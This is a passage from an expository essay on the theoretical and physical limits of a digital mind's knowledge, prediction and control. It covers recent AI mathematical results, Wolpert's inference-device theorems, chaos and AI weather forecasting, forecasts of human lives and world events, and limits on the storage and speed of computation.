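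Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave a model about 4,000 unsolved problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Solving or making progress on about 9% of unsolved problems is impressive, but the model made no reported progress on the other 91%. More attempts or a better model would presumably solve some of those.

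AI has also changed what experts believe about the limits of computing. One NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Hundreds of papers relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that OpenAI's method also counts all the solutions, which is more than the disproof required.

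Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the new methods are slower than polynomial time, so they don't settle P versus NP. They also have no immediate practical use, and OpenAI was reasonably sure that its method didn't break any encryption. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated. His colleague Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose it, was surprised. As their reactions show, a problem may seem intractable only because nobody has found the right method.

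Other results establish limits that apply to AI too. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows and columns, each has more than six billion terms, but the determinant has a well-known shortcut. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Claude's proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The conjecture is related to P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it.

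OpenAI published its own proof of the conjecture on the same day. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the company then found the best possible exponent for multiplying two such tables, a basic operation in AI. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, and the new one takes about n²·²⁵. With 10,000 rows, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors that may be very large. OpenAI also proved that no method of this kind can have a lower exponent, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one. According to Root.cz, Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away.

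### Why the theorems still hold

None of these successes conflicts with the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when a certain inequality about divisors holds for every whole number. A short program could test the inequality for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether this program would stop, and now we know that it won't. Alpöge and Claude therefore solved one case of the halting problem. Turing's theorem rules out a method that solves every case, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that the Riemann hypothesis can't be proved.

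Infeasible problems also have many easy cases. If P ≠ NP, every efficient method for an NP-complete problem must fail on some cases, but these may be rare or of little interest. Half of all large numbers are even and a third are divisible by three, so many are easy to start factoring. RSA is difficult to break because it uses numbers made by multiplying two large primes.

A case can also be hard for one method and easy for another. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes without putting two in the same hole. Some standard programs would try one arrangement after another, for an exponential number of steps, while a person can see at once that the task is impossible. Likewise, the hospital mind can count cancers by district instead of examining every group of forty patients. When it needs a rota, it can usually settle for a good one that isn't provably the best.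 We can therefore infer little from worst-case theorems about how well a digital mind would answer typical questions, except where someone has made the question difficult on purpose, as with encryption.

Most consequences aren't worth deriving. If a patient has blood group A, it follows that she has blood group A or was born in Peru, and there is no end to consequences like this. A mind therefore has to choose which questions to pursue, as mathematicians had already done with the Riemann hypothesis.

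It isn't clear how much success in mathematics reveals about other kinds of reasoning. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians can also rely on their starting assumptions much more than a hospital can rely on its records. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If one file gives a patient's blood group as A and another gives it as B, a mind that accepted both files and all their consequences would have to believe every proposition, true or false.

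The mind would do better to treat each entry as probably true, but uncertainty accumulates. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent entries that are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 37%. A program like Lean could check every step from the entries to the conclusion, but it couldn't detect that a clerk had typed the wrong date.

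## Can a mind inside the world predict all of it?

Suppose the hospital mind had complete and accurate data about the whole world, and could instantly work out everything that followed from them. It would still not be in the position of Laplace's intellect, because it is part of the world it is trying to predict, and its predictions are events in that world.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish external from embedded predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and its state at one moment could predict everything in it. A deterministic universe is predictable in this sense because each state fixes all later ones. Embedded predictability means that part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could make the same predictions. They argue that determinism doesn't guarantee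 this, however powerful the computer.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to the hospital mind's screen through a switch. At eleven o'clock, the mind must display whether the lamp will be on or off at noon. The switch then sets the lamp to the opposite of whatever the mind displayed, so the prediction is always wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers use the example of a voter who always does the opposite of what she hears predicted, but they point out that a very simple machine would do as well, so the puzzle doesn't depend on free will. It doesn't depend on ignorance either, since the mind may know exactly how the switch reverses its prediction. It may even know that it will display "off", because neither answer would be right, and that the lamp will therefore be on. But it can't display that correct prediction, because displaying "on" would turn the lamp off.

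An outside observer doesn't have this problem. The laws and the initial state of the universe fix both the mind's prediction, P, and the state of the lamp, A. The observer's own prediction isn't an event in the universe, so it can be set equal to A. The mind's prediction is right only if P = A, and the laws may not allow this.

A fast enough predictor could win by revising its answer at the last moment, as some philosophers thought, but only if it may wait until the switch has no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. Keeping the prediction secret may not help either. In the philosopher Michael Scriven's version, the person who wants to defy the prediction never hears it but has enough information to calculate it.

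Many predictions influence what they predict and still come true. Suppose the hospital mind publishes a forecast of tomorrow's emergency visits, and a high forecast keeps some people away. If 300 − P/2 people come when the forecast is P, then a forecast of 200 will be exactly right. At least one possible forecast will come true whenever the outcome lies within a fixed range and responds continuously to the forecast, so Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in expecting most problems of this kind to have no solution. The lamp problem has no solution because the lamp can only be on or off.

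Other predictions hardly affect their subject. An astronomer's computer pulls on Jupiter gravitationally, but far too weakly to spoil a prediction of Jupiter's orbit.

### Popper on self-prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove that a predictor can't completely predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments. In two of them, Popper argued that a machine lacks the capacity to describe its own act of describing or to contain enough information about itself. The third relies on Gödel's theorem. A computer can't settle whether the information it will hold later is consistent, so Popper inferred that it can't predict whether it will later answer that question.

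Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could reject such questions and print an error message, which would be easy to predict. They set aside the two arguments about capacity because they want a limit that would apply even to a predictor with infinite memory and speed. They say Popper seems to have accepted that his case was not fully convincing.

*Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes Popper's related claim that nobody inside the world can completely predict how knowledge will grow. If the hospital mind could predict every detail of a cure it will discover next year, it would already have discovered the cure. This argument is persuasive, but the mind could still predict that it will find a cure, and perhaps when.

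Takács goes much further, concluding from the paradox of self-prediction that determinism contradicts itself and that no omniscient predictor could exist even in an abstract sense. The lamp seems to be a counterexample, because everything about it is determined and an observer outside the universe could predict it easily.

### Inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved a more general result. He considered the earlier work too informal and some of Popper's statements formally meaningless. Donald MacKay, another early contributor, had claimed that a prediction about someone's future can't allow for the effect of their learning it, but Wolpert points out that control engineers have methods for doing this.

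Wolpert's proof starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe, where a history covers everything that happens at all times. Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions on this set.

- **The set-up, X,** is how someone has prepared the device in a given history, including which question it considers.
- **The conclusion, Y,** is the device's answer in that history, + for yes or − for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

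The quantity Γ that the device is meant to find out, such as the state of a lamp at noon, is also a function of the history. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" This means that in every history with that set-up, Y is + exactly when Γ = γ.

An example with four histories shows how this works. In set-up a, the device considers whether a lamp will be on at noon, and in set-up b, whether the lamp will be off. For the lamps, + means on.

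| History | Set-up X | Conclusion Y | First lamp | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ("on?") | + | + | − |
| 2 | a ("on?") | − | − | + |
| 3 | b ("off?") | + | − | − |
| 4 | b ("off?") | − | + | + |

The device infers the first lamp. It correctly answers whether the lamp will be on in set-up a, and whether it will be off in set-up b. The second lamp is on when the device says no and off when it says yes, so the device is right about this lamp in both histories with set-up b but wrong in both with set-up a.

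No choice of set-ups would solve this problem, for any device.

1. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's conclusion, so that Γ = −Y. To infer Γ, the device must be able to answer the question "Is Γ equal to +?"
2. It therefore needs a set-up in which Y is + exactly when Γ is +, which means that Y = Γ in every history with that set-up.
3. But Γ = −Y, so Y would have to equal −Y in those histories. This is impossible, because + is not −.

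The mind couldn't escape by considering the question it can answer and then reversing the result, because the reversed answer would become its conclusion, and it couldn't infer the opposite of that. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, responds to a similar suggestion about Laplace's intellect. Even if it built a second intellect for the questions the first can't answer, then more of them, and finally an overseer to choose among them, the whole team would still be a single device with a question it couldn't answer.

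The mind can be made to fail even without a lamp. Suppose the universe is deterministic and no two histories ever merge. Consider the set of all states at noon that follow from states in which the mind answers yes at eleven. At ten, the mind is asked whether the universe will be outside this set at noon. If it answers yes at eleven, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside. Either answer is wrong, even though the question seems to be about the whole universe and doesn't mention the mind.

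### Observation, memory and computing power

The definition of inference doesn't depend on the order of events, so the result also applies to observation and memory. For an observation, the set-up is the scientist's question and how she adjusts her instrument, and the conclusion is the answer she reaches after reading it. For a memory, the set-up is a query about the past. No instrument or archive can therefore be infallible about everything. One question a mind's memory must get wrong is whether yesterday's universe was outside the set of states that lead to the mind answering yes today.

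In each case, the device has to be able to answer questions. Wolpert gives the example of a video of a falling tree, encrypted so that a scientist can't decode it. The scientist doesn't observe the fall by watching the video, even though the tree's movements determined what the video contains.

The proof doesn't rely on chaos, which magnifies small errors, or on quantum effects, so it would hold even in a finite, deterministic universe without either. It doesn't depend on limited computing power, so it would also apply to a machine that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. It would hold even if someone gave the machine the correct answer beforehand, because the difficulty lies in the conclusion the machine then reaches.

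### Two minds in one universe

If one device can't answer a certain question, another device might. Wolpert therefore asks whether two devices could infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are independent if every set-up of one can occur with every set-up of the other. If two devices are independent, at least one of them can't infer the other's conclusions.

1. If the first device infers the second, it has a set-up that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂.
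2. If the second infers the first, it has a set-up that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. Because the devices are independent, both set-ups occur together in some history. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

If two hospitals each had an independent mind, at least one of the minds couldn't infallibly predict the other. But minds whose set-ups are linked can sometimes predict each other.

A device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any set-up and correctly answer either question about the conclusion that results. This resembles one computer emulating another on every possible input. Two devices can't strongly infer each other, even if they aren't independent. If they could, the second would have a set-up that guaranteed their conclusions differed, but the first could force the second into that set-up while guaranteeing their conclusions agreed, which is a contradiction.

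Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers all the other devices in its universe and infers every quantity on a given list. A universe can contain at most one universal device, a result Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". No device could be universal if the list included every quantity, because the list would then include the opposite of the device's own conclusion, which the device cannot infer. A universal physical device would also need infinitely many set-ups, and it could be universal only at a single moment, because the same machine a moment later counts as another device.

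Two finite minds also can't each ask everything about the other. Suppose the first can consider n questions and answer yes or no to each, which makes 2n combinations of question and answer. The second would need at least 2n questions to ask about every combination, and the first would then need at least 4n to ask about the second. No finite n is large enough. For the same reason, a finite mind of this kind can't ask everything about itself. This argument is similar to Popper's argument about capacity, but this one has been proved.

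The limit is weaker if occasional errors are allowed. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. In one example, two devices are independent in the sense that every combination of their set-ups can occur, yet they infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1 because their set-ups nearly always match. A stricter limit applies if the set-ups are also statistically independent. If each device then has two equally likely set-ups, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. Both could have an accuracy of 1/2, for instance, by answering one of their two questions perfectly and guessing the other.

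### What this implies for omnipotence

Wolpert also applies the framework to control. A device semi-controls a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a set-up that forces that value. To control the quantity fully, the device must also answer questions about it correctly. For each question and each possible answer, it needs a set-up that makes that answer true and makes the device give it.

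If the hospital mind can choose its answers, it can turn the second lamp on by answering no and off by answering yes. It therefore semi-controls the lamp, but it doesn't fully control it, because it can never correctly answer yes when it considers whether the lamp will be on.

Full control includes inference, so the earlier limits apply to control too. Every device has some quantity it can't control, no device can control its own conclusion, and two independent devices can't control each other.

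Wolpert's definitions allow a device whose set-up fixes the entire history of the universe, and such a device would semi-control every quantity. They also allow bit-based omnipotence. But they exclude a device that combines unlimited power with infallible answers to every question about the effects of that power.

However, if one device had unlimited power, no other device could be independent of it. If one device can force another into a particular set-up, the second isn't free to have a different one at the same time. Wolpert proves that if two devices can each force the other into any set-up, their set-ups are the same apart from their labels. These results resemble the feather argument against two coexisting omnipotent agents, but they don't depend on either agent trying to do anything.

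### A definition of knowledge

Inference is weaker than what people usually mean by knowledge. A device could count as inferring the colour of the sky even if it only ever said, correctly, which colours the sky was not. In the 2017 paper, Wolpert therefore adds conditions. To know that the sky is blue in some set of histories, a device must infer the sky's colour. Within that set, it must also answer yes when the question is whether the sky is blue, and no when the question is whether it is any other colour.

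Some earlier definitions would count a rock on the Moon as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the sunlight. By Wolpert's definition the rock doesn't know, since it can't answer questions.

The definition also avoids the problem of logical omniscience. Imagine a thermometer that can only answer whether the temperature is exactly 10°C. At 10°C, it answers yes and knows the temperature, but it doesn't know that the temperature is therefore above freezing. To infer whether it is above freezing, the thermometer would have to distinguish 5°C from −5°C, and it answers no to both.

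A drawback of Wolpert's definition of knowledge is that a device can know that two statements are both true without knowing that the first is true. Wolpert accepts that this differs from the ordinary meaning of "know" and regards the definition as a stronger form of inference.

The limits on inference apply to knowledge as well. For every device there is some quantity whose value it never knows, and of any two independent devices, at least one never knows what the other concludes. But knowledge is defined so strictly here that a doctor whose blood tests are right 9,999 times out of 10,000 doesn't know anyone's blood group, unless we leave out the histories in which the test fails. We therefore can't infer much from these limits about how many reliable beliefs a mind could have.

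### How much remains knowable

The theorem guarantees only one quantity that a device can't infer, but there may be many more. Each way of labelling the four histories in the table with + and −, using both signs, defines a quantity. There are 14 of these, and the device can infer only two. However, the histories differ only in what the device considers and what it answers, so all 14 quantities are facts about the device itself.

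Most facts a hospital needs aren't like this. Suppose the histories also differ in the patients' blood groups, which the mind's answers don't affect. Suppose too that, for any patient and blood group it considers, the mind says yes if the patient has that group and no otherwise. It then infers every patient's blood group without contradiction, however many patients there are.

Wolpert also proves a more general result of this kind. For any list of quantities, some device infers them all, provided there is some smaller set of histories in which each quantity takes at least two values. But the device in Wolpert's proof answers no to every question that matters, because its set-up picks out, for each question, a history in which no is correct. It is like a doctor who considers whether a patient has blood group A only when the patient has group B. The mind that answers yes or no as the facts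 require is therefore better evidence that very wide knowledge is possible.

The theorem rules out a device that is infallible about everything. A second device can sometimes answer questions that the first cannot, though there will be other questions it cannot answer. The hospital mind could be right about every tumour, every planet and every past event that did not depend on its own answers, and still be unable to predict what the lamp will do.

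The lamp is contrived, but people and machines sometimes have reasons to behave like it. A rival with a copy of the hospital mind and the same data could run the copy, see what it predicted and do something else. Keeping the prediction secret wouldn't prevent this because, as in Scriven's version, the rival could work it out without being told.

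## How far ahead can weather, people and events be forecast?

Weather is hard to predict because it is a chaotic system, which means that small errors about its present state grow exponentially. The paradoxes of self-prediction hardly affect weather forecasts, since a thunderstorm follows the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that because of chaos, even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't do some tasks well. No real mind knows the present exactly, as Laplace's intellect does, because instruments have limited precision, theories are approximate, computers round their numbers, and quantum physics leaves some uncertainty about every atom. In a chaotic system, these errors grow until the forecast is eventually useless. After that, more intelligence doesn't help to predict what will happen,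 or to make plans that depend on knowing it. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could far surpass people at many other tasks.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose that a forecast starts with an error E₀, which doubles every d days. After t days the error is E₀ × 2^(t/d). If the forecast is useful only while its error is below some tolerated level E, setting the two equal gives the prediction horizon:

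t = d × log₂(E/E₀).

If the doubling time d is 1.5 days and the tolerated error is a thousand times the initial one, the forecast horizon is about 15 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Each thousandfold improvement in the instruments' precision would add another 15 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error about 10⁷³ times smaller than the tolerated one. To predict a storm's position to within 100 kilometres, the mind would have to start with an error of about 10⁻⁶⁸ metres, far smaller than an atom, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across.

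The doubling time of small errors is uncertain. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reviewed estimates of three to five days from the 1960s and noted that they tended to shrink as models became more refined. He then made his own estimate from 100 days of forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). He treated the difference between two forecasts for the same day, one made a day earlier than the other, as a small error and measured how such differences grew. The smallest differences took about 3.5 days to double, and larger ones grew more slowly. By fitting a curve to these growth rates, he estimated that very small errors would double in about 2.4 days. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in precision would extend the forecast range by 24 days.

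### Why better measurement may add less and less

The formula uses the same doubling time for all errors, but Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors double faster. An error in the position of a large storm might take three days to double, while an error about a cloud inside the storm would take much less time, and one about an eddy inside the cloud even less. Using a model, he estimated that individual clouds are predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest weather patterns for a few weeks.

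Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the consequence with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms accurately for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features, but if errors in those features double twice as fast, the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarter days. However often the forecaster repeats this, the total never exceeds

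7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Only an initial error of exactly zero would allow a longer forecast. This limit is much stricter than the one in ordinary chaos, where a mind can predict as far ahead as it likes if it measures precisely enough.

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow behave in this way. The 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations show that a fluid's speed can become infinite, which is a related but different result. Forecasts may also still be far from such a limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in simulations of two winter storms, the largest initial errors were in the large-scale patterns, which are much easier to observe than eddies.

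### What AI has added to weather forecasts

Forecasters deal with chaos by giving probabilities. They run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 slightly different forecasts, and if it rains in 15 of them, they put the chance of rain at about 30%. Traditional models solve physical equations on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from past weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

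In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared this model, now called WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For land temperatures in 2022, WeatherNext 2's error score three days ahead was 25% lower than ECMWF's. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's own score by 14%, so AI accounts for only part of the difference. WeatherNext 2 also did better on record heat. Between 9% and 17% of records were hotter than anything in its ensemble, compared with 39% to 45% for ECMWF's.

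Earlier studies had found AI models worse at forecasting record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues reply that those studies mostly used models that give a single forecast. Developers train such models to predict the average of possible outcomes, so their forecasts understate extremes.

The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. By the horizon formula, with d = 1.5, that extra day is equivalent to a 37% cut in the initial error. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center warns that individual models can still "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. ECMWF also runs AI models. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that these models' rain forecasts are as good as those its physics-based model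 makes half a day to a day closer to the event. The AI models predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tend to underestimate their strength.

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026, and dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that its rainfall forecasts are 60% better than its predecessor's. AI also helps with forecasts more than two weeks ahead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes MicroDuet, which came first for every variable in a worldwide real-time contest in autumn 2025, ahead of the corrected forecasts of six government agencies. But entrants in contests of this kind forecast the probability that a whole week will be unusually warm or wet, which is much easier than predicting the weather on a particular day.

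### Do AI models get chaos right?

AI weather models may be so accurate partly because they leave out the fastest error growth. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors in several weather models a thousand times smaller than usual. Palmer explains that small-scale errors then grew very quickly in the physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

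Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this rapid growth in four newer models that produce ensembles. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. Only NeuralGCM began with small-scale errors low enough for rapid growth to be possible, and its errors didn't grow rapidly. The test is limited evidence about the other three models, and it covered forecasts from only one starting date.

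*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast features of the atmosphere. A model trained on these data can learn the average effect of clouds on a storm without tracking individual clouds, so it avoids the errors that come from tracking them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow ones.

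Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes in four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. The 1-hour version comes much closer to reproducing that growth, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Leaving out detail therefore seems to help with forecasting large weather patterns. However, such a model would mislead a digital mind that used it to decide whether to buy better instruments, because it would exaggerate how much they would extend the forecasts.

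The same problem makes the most optimistic recent result harder to interpret. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by the AI model GraphCast to bring them closer to the weather that occurred. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. With a longer period of adjustment, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33, about twice the traditional limit.

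But the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. They also partly corrected GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21%. Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting conditions for such long forecasts exist but leave open whether anyone could find them in time to use them. Their result suggests that two weeks may not be a firm limit for large weather patterns, though GraphCast's coarse grid can't represent the small features that worried Lorenz.

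### Events and statistics

A mind that can't predict a particular event may still be able to predict how often such events happen. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but past records give a good estimate of the number of wet days that month. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

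Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about how the climate will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. It may be possible when something that affects the climate, such as sea surface temperature, changes slowly. The second is about how the climate would differ under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Neither requires a forecast of each day's weather. Lorenz also considered that the climate might stay in one state for a very long time and then switch to another, as it may between ice ages and warmer periods. Statistics from one state would then be a poor guide to the other.

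The hospital mind could use statistics in the same way. If each of 10,000 patients independently has a 2% chance of a heart attack this year, the mind should expect about 200 heart attacks, give or take 14, without knowing who will have one. But the risks may not be independent. A severe heatwave could raise them all at once, and the total would then be much less certain.

### Predicting individual lives

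Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. They note that single neurons can behave chaotically, but say it is unclear how much this affects the whole brain.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for some families and tested the predictions on others.

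The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for getting every prediction exactly right. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. Complex machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

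Four thousand families is a small sample by today's standards. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on Danish records of millions of people's jobs, incomes and illnesses. On the measure they used, it was about 11% better than competing methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. More data and better methods therefore help, though the model still made many mistakes.

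Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families to find out why errors remained. Their 2024 paper separates two sources of error. A model may fail to learn a pattern that the data support, or people who look identical in the data may have different outcomes. A better mind could remove the first kind of error, but reducing the second requires new data, and some of the second kind may depend on events that haven't happened yet. If a girl's grades fall because a parent dies of an illness when she is twelve, no analysis of her records from age nine will predict the fall unless they contain signs of the illness. Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

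### Forecasting world events

Large events can also depend on small causes. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have said how. Kahneman and Klein used this to explain why experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

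Forecasts over months have been more successful. The best participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in the 2010s, became known as superforecasters. They outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, and their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that people aren't necessarily close to them.

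Researchers usually compare forecasters by their Brier scores. If someone gives an event a probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project used a version that doubles these numbers.) On the benchmark ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 72% would get the first score, and someone who always gave it about 68% would get the second. The benchmark's organisers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5, so its score is a poor guide to what the best can do now.

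Even an ideal forecaster would not score zero. If an event has a 30% chance given everything anyone can know, the best possible forecast is 30%, and its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' score of 0.081 comes from this kind of uncertainty.

Learning to forecast also requires feedback. Sotala contrasts weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for next year's election to check its forecast of the result. It could practise on old questions, but only if its training data didn't already contain the answers.

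### Steering without predicting

When Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, several readers replied that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. One pointed out that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever happens. A sound roof, for example, keeps out rain that nobody forecast. Another said that a superintelligence asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on unpredictable events.

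Probabilities are often enough for such preparations. Palmer notes that relief agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster if its forecast probability exceeds a threshold. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of losses in a disaster, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a disaster is above 20%.

Chaos could make a system easier to control, because a tiny push can eventually have a large effect. If the doubling time d is 1.5 days, the effect of a push grows about a thousandfold in 15 days. But the mind's errors about the system grow at the same rate, and it can't tell which way to push unless it knows the system's state more precisely than the size of the push. A single early push therefore can't steer the system further ahead than the mind can forecast.

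Repeated interventions can keep a chaotic system close to its intended path for as long as they continue. Suppose the mind measures the system once a day and corrects any deviation it finds, leaving only its measurement error. That error grows by a factor of about 1.6 before the next correction. If the mind loses contact for 15 days, the deviation grows about a thousandfold. A commenter on the LessWrong version wrote that a chaotic system that loses its connection to the controller "will stop doing what you said to". Weather might need very frequent corrections, because small eddies keep disturbing the larger flow.

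Other people and machines make steering events harder still. A commenter argued that agents much less intelligent than the mind can undo its interventions if they observe the system more often than it does, and that they can stop the mind from anticipating their decisions by basing them on random numbers.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictability might also protect people from manipulation, since a mind that can't predict someone's reactions will find it harder to control them precisely over a long period. One reader objected that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent. A swindler who writes to a million people needs only one in a thousand to reply and doesn't have to know which ones. Controlling a particular person for years is harder. Another reader thought that if it required constant intervention, a retreat into nature might break the influence.

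## What do the laws of physics allow a computer to store and process?

A digital mind needs physical hardware to remember, forecast or control anything. Even if engineers made no mistakes, the hardware's energy, size and temperature would limit what the mind could do. Physicists can calculate some of these limits without knowing how the hardware works, because the limits follow from laws that apply to anything that stores or changes a bit.

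### Storage

To store n bits, an object needs 2ⁿ states that can be told apart. Quantum physics allows only a finite number of distinguishable states in a region of limited size and energy, because very small differences in position and speed blur together. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein worked out the maximum in 1981. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the Bekenstein bound as

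I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2).

Here I is the number of bits, E is the energy in the region, including the energy of its mass, and R is its radius. The speed of light is c, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A one-litre sphere that weighs a kilogram has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

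Black holes reach this bound, but ordinary objects fall far short of it. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could store at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five million gigabytes, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

### Speed

The more energy a bit has, the faster it can change. A simple quantum bit combines a state with no energy and a state with energy 2E, so its average energy is E. The two parts drift out of step, like pendulums that swing at different rates, and when they have drifted by half a cycle, a 0 has become a 1. This takes πħ/(2E) seconds. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that no system with an average energy of E above its minimum can move between two fully distinguishable states any faster. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

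2E/(πħ)

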